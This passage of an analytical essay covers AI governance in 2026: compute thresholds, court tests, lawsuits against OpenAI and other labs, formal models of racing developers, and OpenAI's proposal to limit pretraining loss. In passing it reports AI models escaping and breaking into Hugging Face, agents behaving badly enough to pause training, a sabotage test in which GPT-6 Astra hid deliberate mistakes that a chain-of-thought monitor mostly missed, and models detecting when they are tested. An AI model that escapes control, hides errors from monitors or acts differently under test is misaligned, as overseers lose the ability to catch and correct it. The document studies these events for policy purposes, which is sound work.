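These thresholds have practical advantages. Before a run begins, a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use, so it can tell which rules will apply. Small companies and university laboratories, which can't afford runs that large, don't have to do any paperwork. California also counts the computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original run, so a developer can't avoid the law by moving work from pretraining into later stages.

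But the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. If better methods cut it by two-thirds every year, a model that needed slightly more than 10²⁶ operations when California's law took effect would need less than 10²⁵ a little over two years later. The developer could then release an equally dangerous model without having to report on it to California, and the model would also fall below the European threshold.

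The EU can partly correct for the limits of its compute threshold, which creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it based on its capabilities. In California, the legislature would have to change the threshold, though a state department must recommend updates every year.

A computing threshold makes most sense for deciding which companies have to answer questions. None of these laws uses one to decide which models are too dangerous to release, and it would be a poor way to do so.

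### What the federal government can do

The US government has no general power to license AI models, but in June 2026 it still had a lot of influence over their release. Its export-control order took Anthropic's newest models offline, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI might have been legally free to refuse. But it had just seen its main competitor lose its best product overnight, and a company in that position could easily treat a request as an order.

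Little is known about what officials looked for before they approved a broad release of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements, the first of which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024. But officials can't use a test to decide on a release until somebody decides what result is good enough. Unless that standard is published, developers can't prepare to meet it, and the public can't tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason.

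The bypass that prompted the order against Fable 5 apparently gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. A published standard that compared a model with what was already available might have prevented the shutdown. If the danger had been new, officials could have used the standard to explain their decision.

By September the administration preferred voluntary promises. The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but has no penalties. A company that publicly promised an audit and never carried it out might face a claim that it had deceived its customers. A successful claim could lead to a penalty for the broken promise, but it wouldn't give anyone the power to stop the model's release.

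Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that Congress had passed no law on the subject by the November elections, but that the Democrats won control in them and have stressed the need to regulate AI. President Trump, whose signature a bill would normally need, has encouraged companies to police themselves but has said he is open to more safeguards.

### The court test in Anthropic's draft bill

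In October Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which the company had been showing to members of Congress. Mowshowitz describes it as a variation on an existing bill, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The outside evaluators who checked the companies wouldn't need a licence.

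An advantage of the court test is that a judge would hear both sides and the government would have to produce evidence. The government probably couldn't have met the test for Fable 5, so customers might have kept a model that turned out to add little to the existing danger. The test would also make it harder for a president to punish a company for political reasons by calling its product unsafe.

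But Anthropic's draft puts the burden of proof on the government, which would have less information than the company. A company could release its model unless the government proved a catastrophe was coming, and much of the evidence would be on the company's own computers. By contrast, a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first show that the drug is safe and effective.

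The word "imminent" is also a problem, because a model that helps biologists design dangerous viruses might lead to a disaster only years later, after long laboratory work. The government could then lose the case even if it was right about the danger. GPT-6 Astra would also be a difficult case. OpenAI had put the model in its highest category for hacking ability, but it had safeguards and evidence that they worked. A judge could reasonably have found the risk serious but not found a catastrophe imminent.

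A bill could shift the burden of proof to developers without requiring a licence for every model. For example, if a developer's own tests put a model in the most dangerous category, the developer would have to persuade an agency that its safeguards were adequate. Courts could still review the agency's decision. Developers might become reluctant to put their models in that category, so someone outside the company would have to check the ratings too.

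The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Mowshowitz thought this was serious enough to make passing the bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing". Anthropic said the wording on state laws wasn't precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

### California's case against OpenAI

While Congress debated, several states and campaign groups went to court. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, with public nuisance as one of the main claims (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community has a right to, such as clean water or safe streets.

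California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents that summer. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of misleading people and of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. According to Johnson, the state's complaint describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws. Bonta later wrote that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

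OpenAI has admitted that it underestimated the escaped models and so left them without the monitoring it now requires. This admission could help both sides. If OpenAI underestimated the models, it may not have "knowingly" exposed anyone to that particular danger. But a court could also find that a careful company would have monitored a model built to be good at hacking, especially after switching off its usual safeguards.

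California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The state says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and withheld the full list of incidents it knew about. OpenAI hasn't yet had to answer these allegations in court. If they are true, invited assessors may be able to see things at OpenAI that the state has failed to get by subpoena.

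The case was less than three weeks old in early December, and a court would have to decide many factual questions before imposing a lasting remedy, so the suit is unlikely to affect any release planned for this winter. It could have a stronger effect on how companies run their tests, because a ruling against OpenAI would make a model's escape expensive for its developer.

### The attempt to stop more capable models

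Four days before California sued, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI made a much broader request than the state's. They asked another San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or releasing more capable systems. They also want to stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into such systems by themselves, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

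The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court order a business to stop unlawful or unfair practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five allegedly unlawful practices, including building AI that improves itself and trying to build artificial general intelligence. Much of the argument depends on warnings from the companies' own leaders. Amodei, for instance, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four.

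The nonprofits first have to show they are entitled to sue, because this law requires a plaintiff to have lost money or property. They claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. That may be enough, because in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, California's Supreme Court allowed an organisation to sue after it spent staff time responding to a practice that threatened its mission.

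It will be harder to show that developing a more capable model is unlawful. California courts have sometimes used public nuisance law boldly. In 2017 an appeal court upheld an order making three companies pay to deal with lead paint in older homes, decades after they had promoted it. But lead paint was already in people's houses, and doctors knew what it did to children. Most of the harm in the nonprofits' case hasn't happened, and even honest, well-informed estimates of its probability, such as Amodei's one in four, are guesses.

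But if courts treat an executive's warning as a confession, other executives will have good reason to stop giving warnings.

Even a sympathetic judge would have trouble writing an order against "more capable" models. A company has to be able to tell what a court has forbidden, and "more capable" could refer to a benchmark score, the length of task a model can finish or something else. A new model might be better at mathematics and worse at writing. The judge would have to choose a measurement, decide which existing model set the limit, and find someone to check compliance. In effect, the court would be setting a stopping criterion for the whole industry, which the companies, Congress and the states have all avoided doing.

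No court had ruled on the case by November 13, and no company had filed a response. Meta declined to comment and the other companies didn't immediately reply to reporters, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News. If a judge granted the order, companies that ignored it could be punished for contempt of court, a far stronger sanction than any in SB 53.

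Other states have asked for narrower orders. In October, eight sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Nobody knows how to prove that, so the order would amount to a permanent ban if a judge applied the condition strictly, though a more lenient judge might accept the results of OpenAI's own tests.

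Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children and other users, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and wouldn't resume until it had more safeguards. The pause ended before the court process did. By October 23, OpenAI was describing how it would resume frontier training. Florida's request was still pending on November 13, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out four days later.

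An order in the Florida case would also bind only OpenAI, not Anthropic, Google or Chinese developers. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, raised that objection when Florida filed its request, and called for policies that "apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company".

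## Whether the lack of a shared end point causes a race

OpenAI objects to the Florida order for a reason common in the industry, which is that a company forced to stop alone loses ground to rivals that carry on. The evidence suggests that AI companies would compete with or without a shared end point, and that some kinds of end point would make them hurry more. But it also suggests that once the danger is high enough that they would all rather slow down, the lack of an agreed place to stop makes it harder for them to do so together.

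### The end points developers have named

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It worried that the last stage of building AGI would become a race without time for safety. So it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

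The promise at least includes a number, but an outsider couldn't check whether the condition had been met. It depends on a forecast, and well-informed people could put a rival's chances at 30% or at 70%. OpenAI would also judge whether the rival shared its values. The promise wouldn't have ended the effort to build AGI, since OpenAI would have helped the rival finish.

It is unclear whether the promise still holds. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles in April without repeating it, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the charter containing the promise stayed on the company's website. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI must work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work", but he doesn't say who would decide that such a period had begun.

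OpenAI's contract with its longtime backer Microsoft also used to depend on AGI. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. Willison (2026) describes their attempts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under a 2023 agreement, AGI reportedly meant systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before then, its models had to stay within computing limits, which OpenAI described as far above the size of the leading systems of the time.

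The companies dropped the idea in April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Quartz (2026) and Willison both took this to mean that the contract no longer depends on AGI.

The expert panel was the closest of these arrangements to an outside check, but its job would have been hard. "We really don't have a single test yet for AGI," the AI researcher Toby Walsh told the Australian Computer Society. Accountants can count profits, but the profit test depended on what the systems could earn, which is another forecast. High profits also wouldn't show whether a model was dangerous.

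In September 2026, Brockman, one of OpenAI's leaders, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, its own end point. He left users to judge whether Astra qualified, according to Axios. He also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler. Tech Trenches, a commentary site, pointed out that the launch materials didn't show how Astra met the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI paused training later that month because of how its agents had behaved, not because it had reached its end point, and later released another Astra model.

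Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely is even harder to check, because outsiders can't observe what a company believes. They could check a promise to stop after a particular result, such as repeated failures to remove a dangerous tendency from a model.

### A model of teams racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early formal argument that competition makes AI more dangerous. In its model, $n$ teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

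A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. If $e$ is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if $e$ is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a $1/n$ chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of a rival is worth $se$ to it. But the team might have won anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely, at an expected cost of $\varepsilon/n$. The teams have no reason to change course once the gain equals the cost:

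$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

The chance of disaster is therefore $1 - \mu/(en)$, or zero if $\mu$ is at least $en$. More teams or more enmity raises it. A larger $\mu$ lowers it, because a team then gains less from skimping on safety.

The table gives the chance of disaster when $\mu$ is 1. It also covers teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's, using the formulas Armstrong and colleagues derived for each case.

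| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but can lower it if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking.

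These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes that the first AI decides everything and that teams choose their level of safety once and can't react to one another. The model also assumes that the race has a definite end, when one team wins, so it can show how a race makes AI more dangerous but not whether a missing end point causes the race.

### Two firms that both lose by hurrying

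Firms can face the same pressure even when there is no end point. Suppose two firms share a market worth $100 billion, and each can build its next model carefully or in a hurry. If they make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one hurries, it gets 80%. Hurrying also risks a disaster that wipes out the market for both. That risk depends on the most advanced model, so it is the same whether one firm hurries or both do.

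| This firm | Its rival | Share of the market | Expected income if the risk is 20% | Expected income if the risk is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 50% | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Hurries | Careful | 80% | $64 billion | $48 billion |
| Careful | Hurries | 20% | $16 billion | $12 billion |
| Hurries | Hurries | 50% | $40 billion | $30 billion |

At a 20% risk of disaster, a firm does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. It expects $64 billion instead of $50 billion against a careful rival, and $40 billion instead of $16 billion against a hurried one. So both hurry and expect $40 billion each, although each would expect $50 billion if neither hurried. These figures include the firms' own losses from a disaster but not everyone else's.

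An agreement on how capable AI should eventually become would not change these figures, but a penalty for hurrying would. A firm that expected to pay more than $24 billion would choose to be careful whatever its rival did.

At a 40% risk, a firm with a careful rival now prefers to be careful too, because hurrying would bring in $2 billion less. But if the rival hurries, the firm still does better by hurrying. The firms could therefore end up both being careful or both hurrying, depending on how much they trust each other. With these figures, a firm should be careful only if it is more than 90% sure that its rival will be.

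### When companies would stop if their rivals did

Some executives describe being in a situation like the 40% case. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach.

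The economists Fudenberg and Koh start from that exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). In their model, two firms advance a technology until each decides to stop for good, and advancing it risks disaster. A firm carries on whatever its rival does when the risk is low compared with the profits, but when the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival also stops. If each firm can see at once that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, or have too little trust in each other's good sense, they can end up in a race that neither ever leaves, which makes disaster certain.

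Their second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), includes something close to a shared end point. Firms can pause and restart, and a safety threshold rises at a steady rate as safety research improves. There is no risk of disaster as long as neither firm exceeds the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing at full speed with pacing, in which firms that are level with each other at the threshold advance only as fast as it rises. When disaster is unlikely, racing is stable and lasting joint pacing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms could settle into either, and at high levels only pacing is stable.

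Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal models, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close just gives them a reason to hurry. Firms that can respond to each other can also reward restraint. AI companies train and release models repeatedly, so the newer models of the race, which allow such responses, are probably the better guide. They strengthen the case for letting outsiders see what companies are building.

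However, Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms can see the safety threshold and agree on where it is. Real companies have separate safety frameworks, and each can rewrite its own. The best argument that a missing end point matters is that companies wanting to slow down together would first have to agree on one, and they would have reason to keep going until they did.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much each cause of a race matters. His model covers three companies during a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing companies finish this period in 18 months. Applying the same rule to all three on how much computing they devote to making models more capable would stretch it to 69 months and cut the chance of a catastrophe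 from 75% to about 4%. A company that followed the rule alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow down only partly.

Gan attributes the gap in risk to competition for a commercial prize and to each company bearing only part of the danger it creates. In his main calculation, competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. In the same model, companies that published every finding immediately would slow to the coordinated pace even without an end point, because none of them could get ahead.

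The speed and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as illustrations. Gan's assumptions also partly determine how important the contest appears. Gan assumes that racing companies spend half of their computing on research, finds that impatience and shared danger can't explain that much spending, and sets the strength of the contest to make up the difference. If some companies are hurrying because of scientific ambition or national rivalry, the model's estimate of the commercial prize's effect would include those motives too.

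There is a little evidence from real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them one and a half steps and paid more, but raised their chance of a setback after winning or drawing. From the fifth round the game could end at any time, so players didn't know how long the race would last.

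Players were no more careful when the greatest possible risk was 90% than when it was 60%, although the researchers had predicted they would be. But players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and falling behind tended to have the same effect. This is weak evidence about companies, because the researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed. Every pair also faced an uncertain ending, so the experiment can't show whether a known end point would have made players more careful.

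### What a finish line does to a race

In 1919 Raymond Orteig, a New York hotel owner, offered $25,000 for the first nonstop flight between New York and Paris. The contest had a clear end point, and the prize gave contestants a reason to hurry. Six men died in attempts before Charles Lindbergh won in 1927, flying alone in a single-engined plane and carrying no radio, to save weight. Requiring every plane to pass an inspection before takeoff would have slowed the contestants down.

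AGI can work like the prize in a race. Altman wrote in April 2026 that it has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", Euronews reported. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft added a financial reason to get there first, because OpenAI had to share its revenue only until the panel verified AGI. Giving the industry a target could therefore make the race worse. The industry lacks a limit, and that limit would have to be one that companies gain nothing by reaching early.

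The rivalry would continue without a target. AI companies compete for customers today, whatever they expect to build in ten years, and they recruit from the same small pool of researchers. Governments have their own reasons to hurry, such as the fear of falling behind a rival state. But even national rivalry depends on how much the winner gains. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two countries, in which a country that wins safely gets 1 and one that loses safely gets $1 - W$, where $W$ is the size of the winner's advantage. If $W$ is small, a country has little reason to accept the dangers of racing, and self-interest can lead both to a moratorium.

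Drug companies also race one another with no agreed end point, but regulators keep drugs fairly safe by checking each one before it is sold, as they do with aircraft. Such checks work less well for AI, because a model can do harm before its release.

OpenAI once tried to limit the prize by capping its shareholders' returns. It explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that it did this so it wouldn't have a reason to "capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. If Gan is right about the importance of the prize, the cap addressed a main cause of the race more directly than any definition of AGI could. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

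### How developers respond to their rivals

Competition has affected what companies promise. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. It would also keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time, and OpenAI has since begun to rewrite the framework.

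These conditions are sensible, and OpenAI couldn't use the clause in secret without breaking its word. But they still allow OpenAI to lower its standards in response to a careless competitor.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause alone if its safeguards weren't ready. In its new policy, it argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to PC Gamer. Kaplan said it didn't make sense to commit alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. Other policies may have weakened for several reasons at once, but Anthropic explicitly named competition as one of its reasons.

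*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and warns that this could weaken standards across the industry. Suppose each developer will release a model only if it raises the existing danger by no more than a tenth. After ten releases that each add the full tenth, the danger would be about 2.6 times as high, even though each release added little.

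It is harder to tell whether competition has shortened testing. The Decoder mentions reports from 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. That would fit with rival launches making delay more harmful to the company. But OpenAI also had a technical reason to test faster. It could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and wanted automated tests that could keep up.

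The evidence from frequent releases has the same problem. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all announced updates to their leading models in the first week of September 2026. On November 18, Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The companies are clearly competing hard, but a developer that releases four modest updates may be taking less risk than one that combines them into a single large release.

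Companies have also accepted delays that we wouldn't expect in a simple race. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI paused training twice and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic put off a pretraining run for at least six weeks. This behaviour fits the 40% case in the two-firm example better than the 20% case, because the companies became more careful as the danger became clearer. But the delays were fairly short, so they don't show what a company would do if caution meant losing its lead for good.

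Amodei believes that competition can also improve safety, through what he calls a "race to the top". In hiring, for example, when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

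Amodei admits a tension in this strategy. A leading company has more influence on its rivals, but by staying ahead it also speeds up the whole field. He has an interest in describing the strategy as a success, although at least one case fits his account. In September, Anthropic committed to having outside assessors inside the company, and OpenAI announced its own two months later. OpenAI was also under pressure after the Hugging Face break-in, so Anthropic's example may not have been the main reason.

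A race to the top probably works best for practices that take little time to copy. A company can host a few assessors without losing much time, but matching a competitor's six-week delay would set it back about six weeks. Competition for staff and customers could therefore raise standards for testing and disclosure while doing little to slow development. To slow it, Amodei looks to coordination across the industry, though he warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some forms would be legally difficult without government support.

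### How far scaling can go

The race would eventually slow if companies ran out of electricity, chips, data or money. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, its largest training run at the time. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations per second for 100 days, the run used about 9 × 10²⁶ operations. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the supply of power and chips would allow a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, more than 200 times as many.

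The table shows roughly what that would mean with today's technology. It assumes that each chip costs $40,000 and draws two kilowatts, including cooling.

| | A run on 100,000 chips | A run 200 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 20 million |
| Power | 0.2 gigawatts | 40 gigawatts |
| Cost of the chips | $4 billion | $800 billion |

Forty gigawatts is about 8% of average US electricity use. The $800 billion is more than three times the $250 billion of computing services that OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy from Microsoft over several years. Better chips would reduce all these figures, and a longer run would need fewer chips. If computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, developers would reach that scale in just under four years.

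Text could run short sooner. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. The 2022 scaling formula implies that a model with ten trillion parameters would need most of that text, and training it would take only about 15 times as many operations as the estimate for Astra's run. Nobody knows how much text written by other models can add to the usable supply.

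Scaling has limits, but they are unrelated to safety. OpenAI placed Astra in its most dangerous category for hacking when developers were still far from the limits on power and chips. Better methods could also keep raising capability after computing power stopped growing. The limits also move, because companies that run short of power build more power stations. A shortage might intensify the rivalry, since a company that secured the last available chips would also be keeping them from its competitors.

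Unlike a voluntary pause, a shortage that affected every company equally would not make any of them fall behind, and it would give safety research time to catch up. But in Fudenberg and Koh's second model, a technology that has stopped advancing remains dangerous for as long as it is above the safety threshold. If a shortage of electricity stopped AI from advancing at a level that would take researchers five years to make safe, people would live with the danger for those five years.

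## Proposals for a limit that all developers would respect

A deliberate limit could stop AI at a level that people had judged safe and hold it there until researchers could handle stronger AI, whereas a shortage would stop it at whatever level it had reached when the electricity ran out. Campaigners asked for limits in 2023 and 2025 without saying how to measure them. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a measurement, and his counterpart at Anthropic replied twelve days later that it wouldn't be enough by itself.

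### The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter. It called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. The letter called for governments to impose the pause if the companies didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company that July.

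No leading developer agreed to the pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, so the company may have come close to meeting the letter's terms without accepting them. It was hard to tell, because the letter didn't define "more powerful". The six-month minimum also wasn't tied to how long the safety rules would take to write.

Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents, and he compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two before they reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. His argument is fair for laboratory research, but governments could have used a pause in 2023 to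 write laws and work out how to inspect training runs, neither of which depended on how capable the models were.

In an October 2025 statement, the same institute called instead for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would be lifted only once there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Bengio signed this statement too, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field.

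This was an improvement on a six-month pause, since the ban would end once there was scientific consensus and public support. A government could measure public support with a vote. Scientific consensus is harder to establish, though climate scientists have a formal process for it. The bigger difficulty is knowing when the ban applies. A developer can't tell before a training run whether the model will outperform everyone at nearly everything, and by the time tests show that it does, the model already exists. Enforcers would need a warning sign that they could measure during development.

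### OpenAI's proposed limit on pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by pretraining loss and agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

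To measure the loss, a developer shows the pretrained model a text it has never seen and records the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Over $n$ tokens, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

Perplexity is $e^L$, so the two measures carry the same information. The quantity $e^{-L}$ is easier to picture, as it is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token. OpenAI has tracked the loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), and from GPT-3.5 onwards it has measured it on some of its own code. The table combines the main figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and a longer Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).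 The last column assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |
| The next window | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

At a loss of about 0.76, OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to become harder to check for hidden faults, because they will be better at detecting when they are being trained or tested.

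He has good reasons for choosing this measure. It summarises a wide range of abilities in a single number, and it doesn't max out as benchmarks do. It could be a warning sign of an ability that nobody has thought to test. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns to act.

### How soon OpenAI could reach the next window

Developers also have little time to agree on a limit, judging by OpenAI's figures. Cotra and Denain (2026), analysts at METR, fitted two straight lines to the published points in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four months. At the older rate, these reductions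 would have taken between one and a half and two and a half years.

The exact speed-up is uncertain. The newer line covers less than a year, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during that time. If OpenAI didn't correct for the change, some of the flat stretch could be an artefact. OpenAI admits its test text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the whole shape of the curve could be an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

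Anthropic's own curve, measured on different code by a different company, makes an artefact less likely. Its loss fell by 0.034 in the 23 months between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It then fell by 0.025 in seven months of 2026, from Mythos Preview to an unreleased model in November, which is about two and a half times as fast.

### What the proposal leaves open

Pachocki doesn't say what the first limit should be, when it should take effect or who would judge whether a company had crossed it. Soon after the post came out, OpenAI employees confirmed that they weren't making a specific proposal (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The Rupture Brief quotes Pachocki telling MIT Technology Review in December, "We must establish a stopping point," so he evidently thinks the limit has yet to be set.

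OpenAI already has a model at 0.732, so a limit of 0.75 would come too late for OpenAI unless the company agreed to shelve that model. A limit at the start of the next window would leave room for only a small further improvement.

The milestone for lifting the limit is also vague. Pachocki's example is a successor to today's monitors that read a model's chain of thought, but somebody would have to decide how good the successor must be. One of OpenAI's existing tests could help. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to make deliberate mistakes and hide them, and a monitor caught fewer than 11%. The companies could agree not to cross the limit until a new monitor catches, say, 95% of such mistakes in tests designed by outsiders. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that any test can provide strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he's right, the companies would have to keep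 the limit indefinitely or lift it on weak evidence.

A more basic objection is that nobody knows which losses are dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than twenty years, remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. This makes it difficult to defend a limit of 0.70 over one of 0.72 or 0.67. It's also a reason for caution, because a developer needs a limit more when it can't predict what its next model will do.

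### Why reinforcement learning escapes the limit

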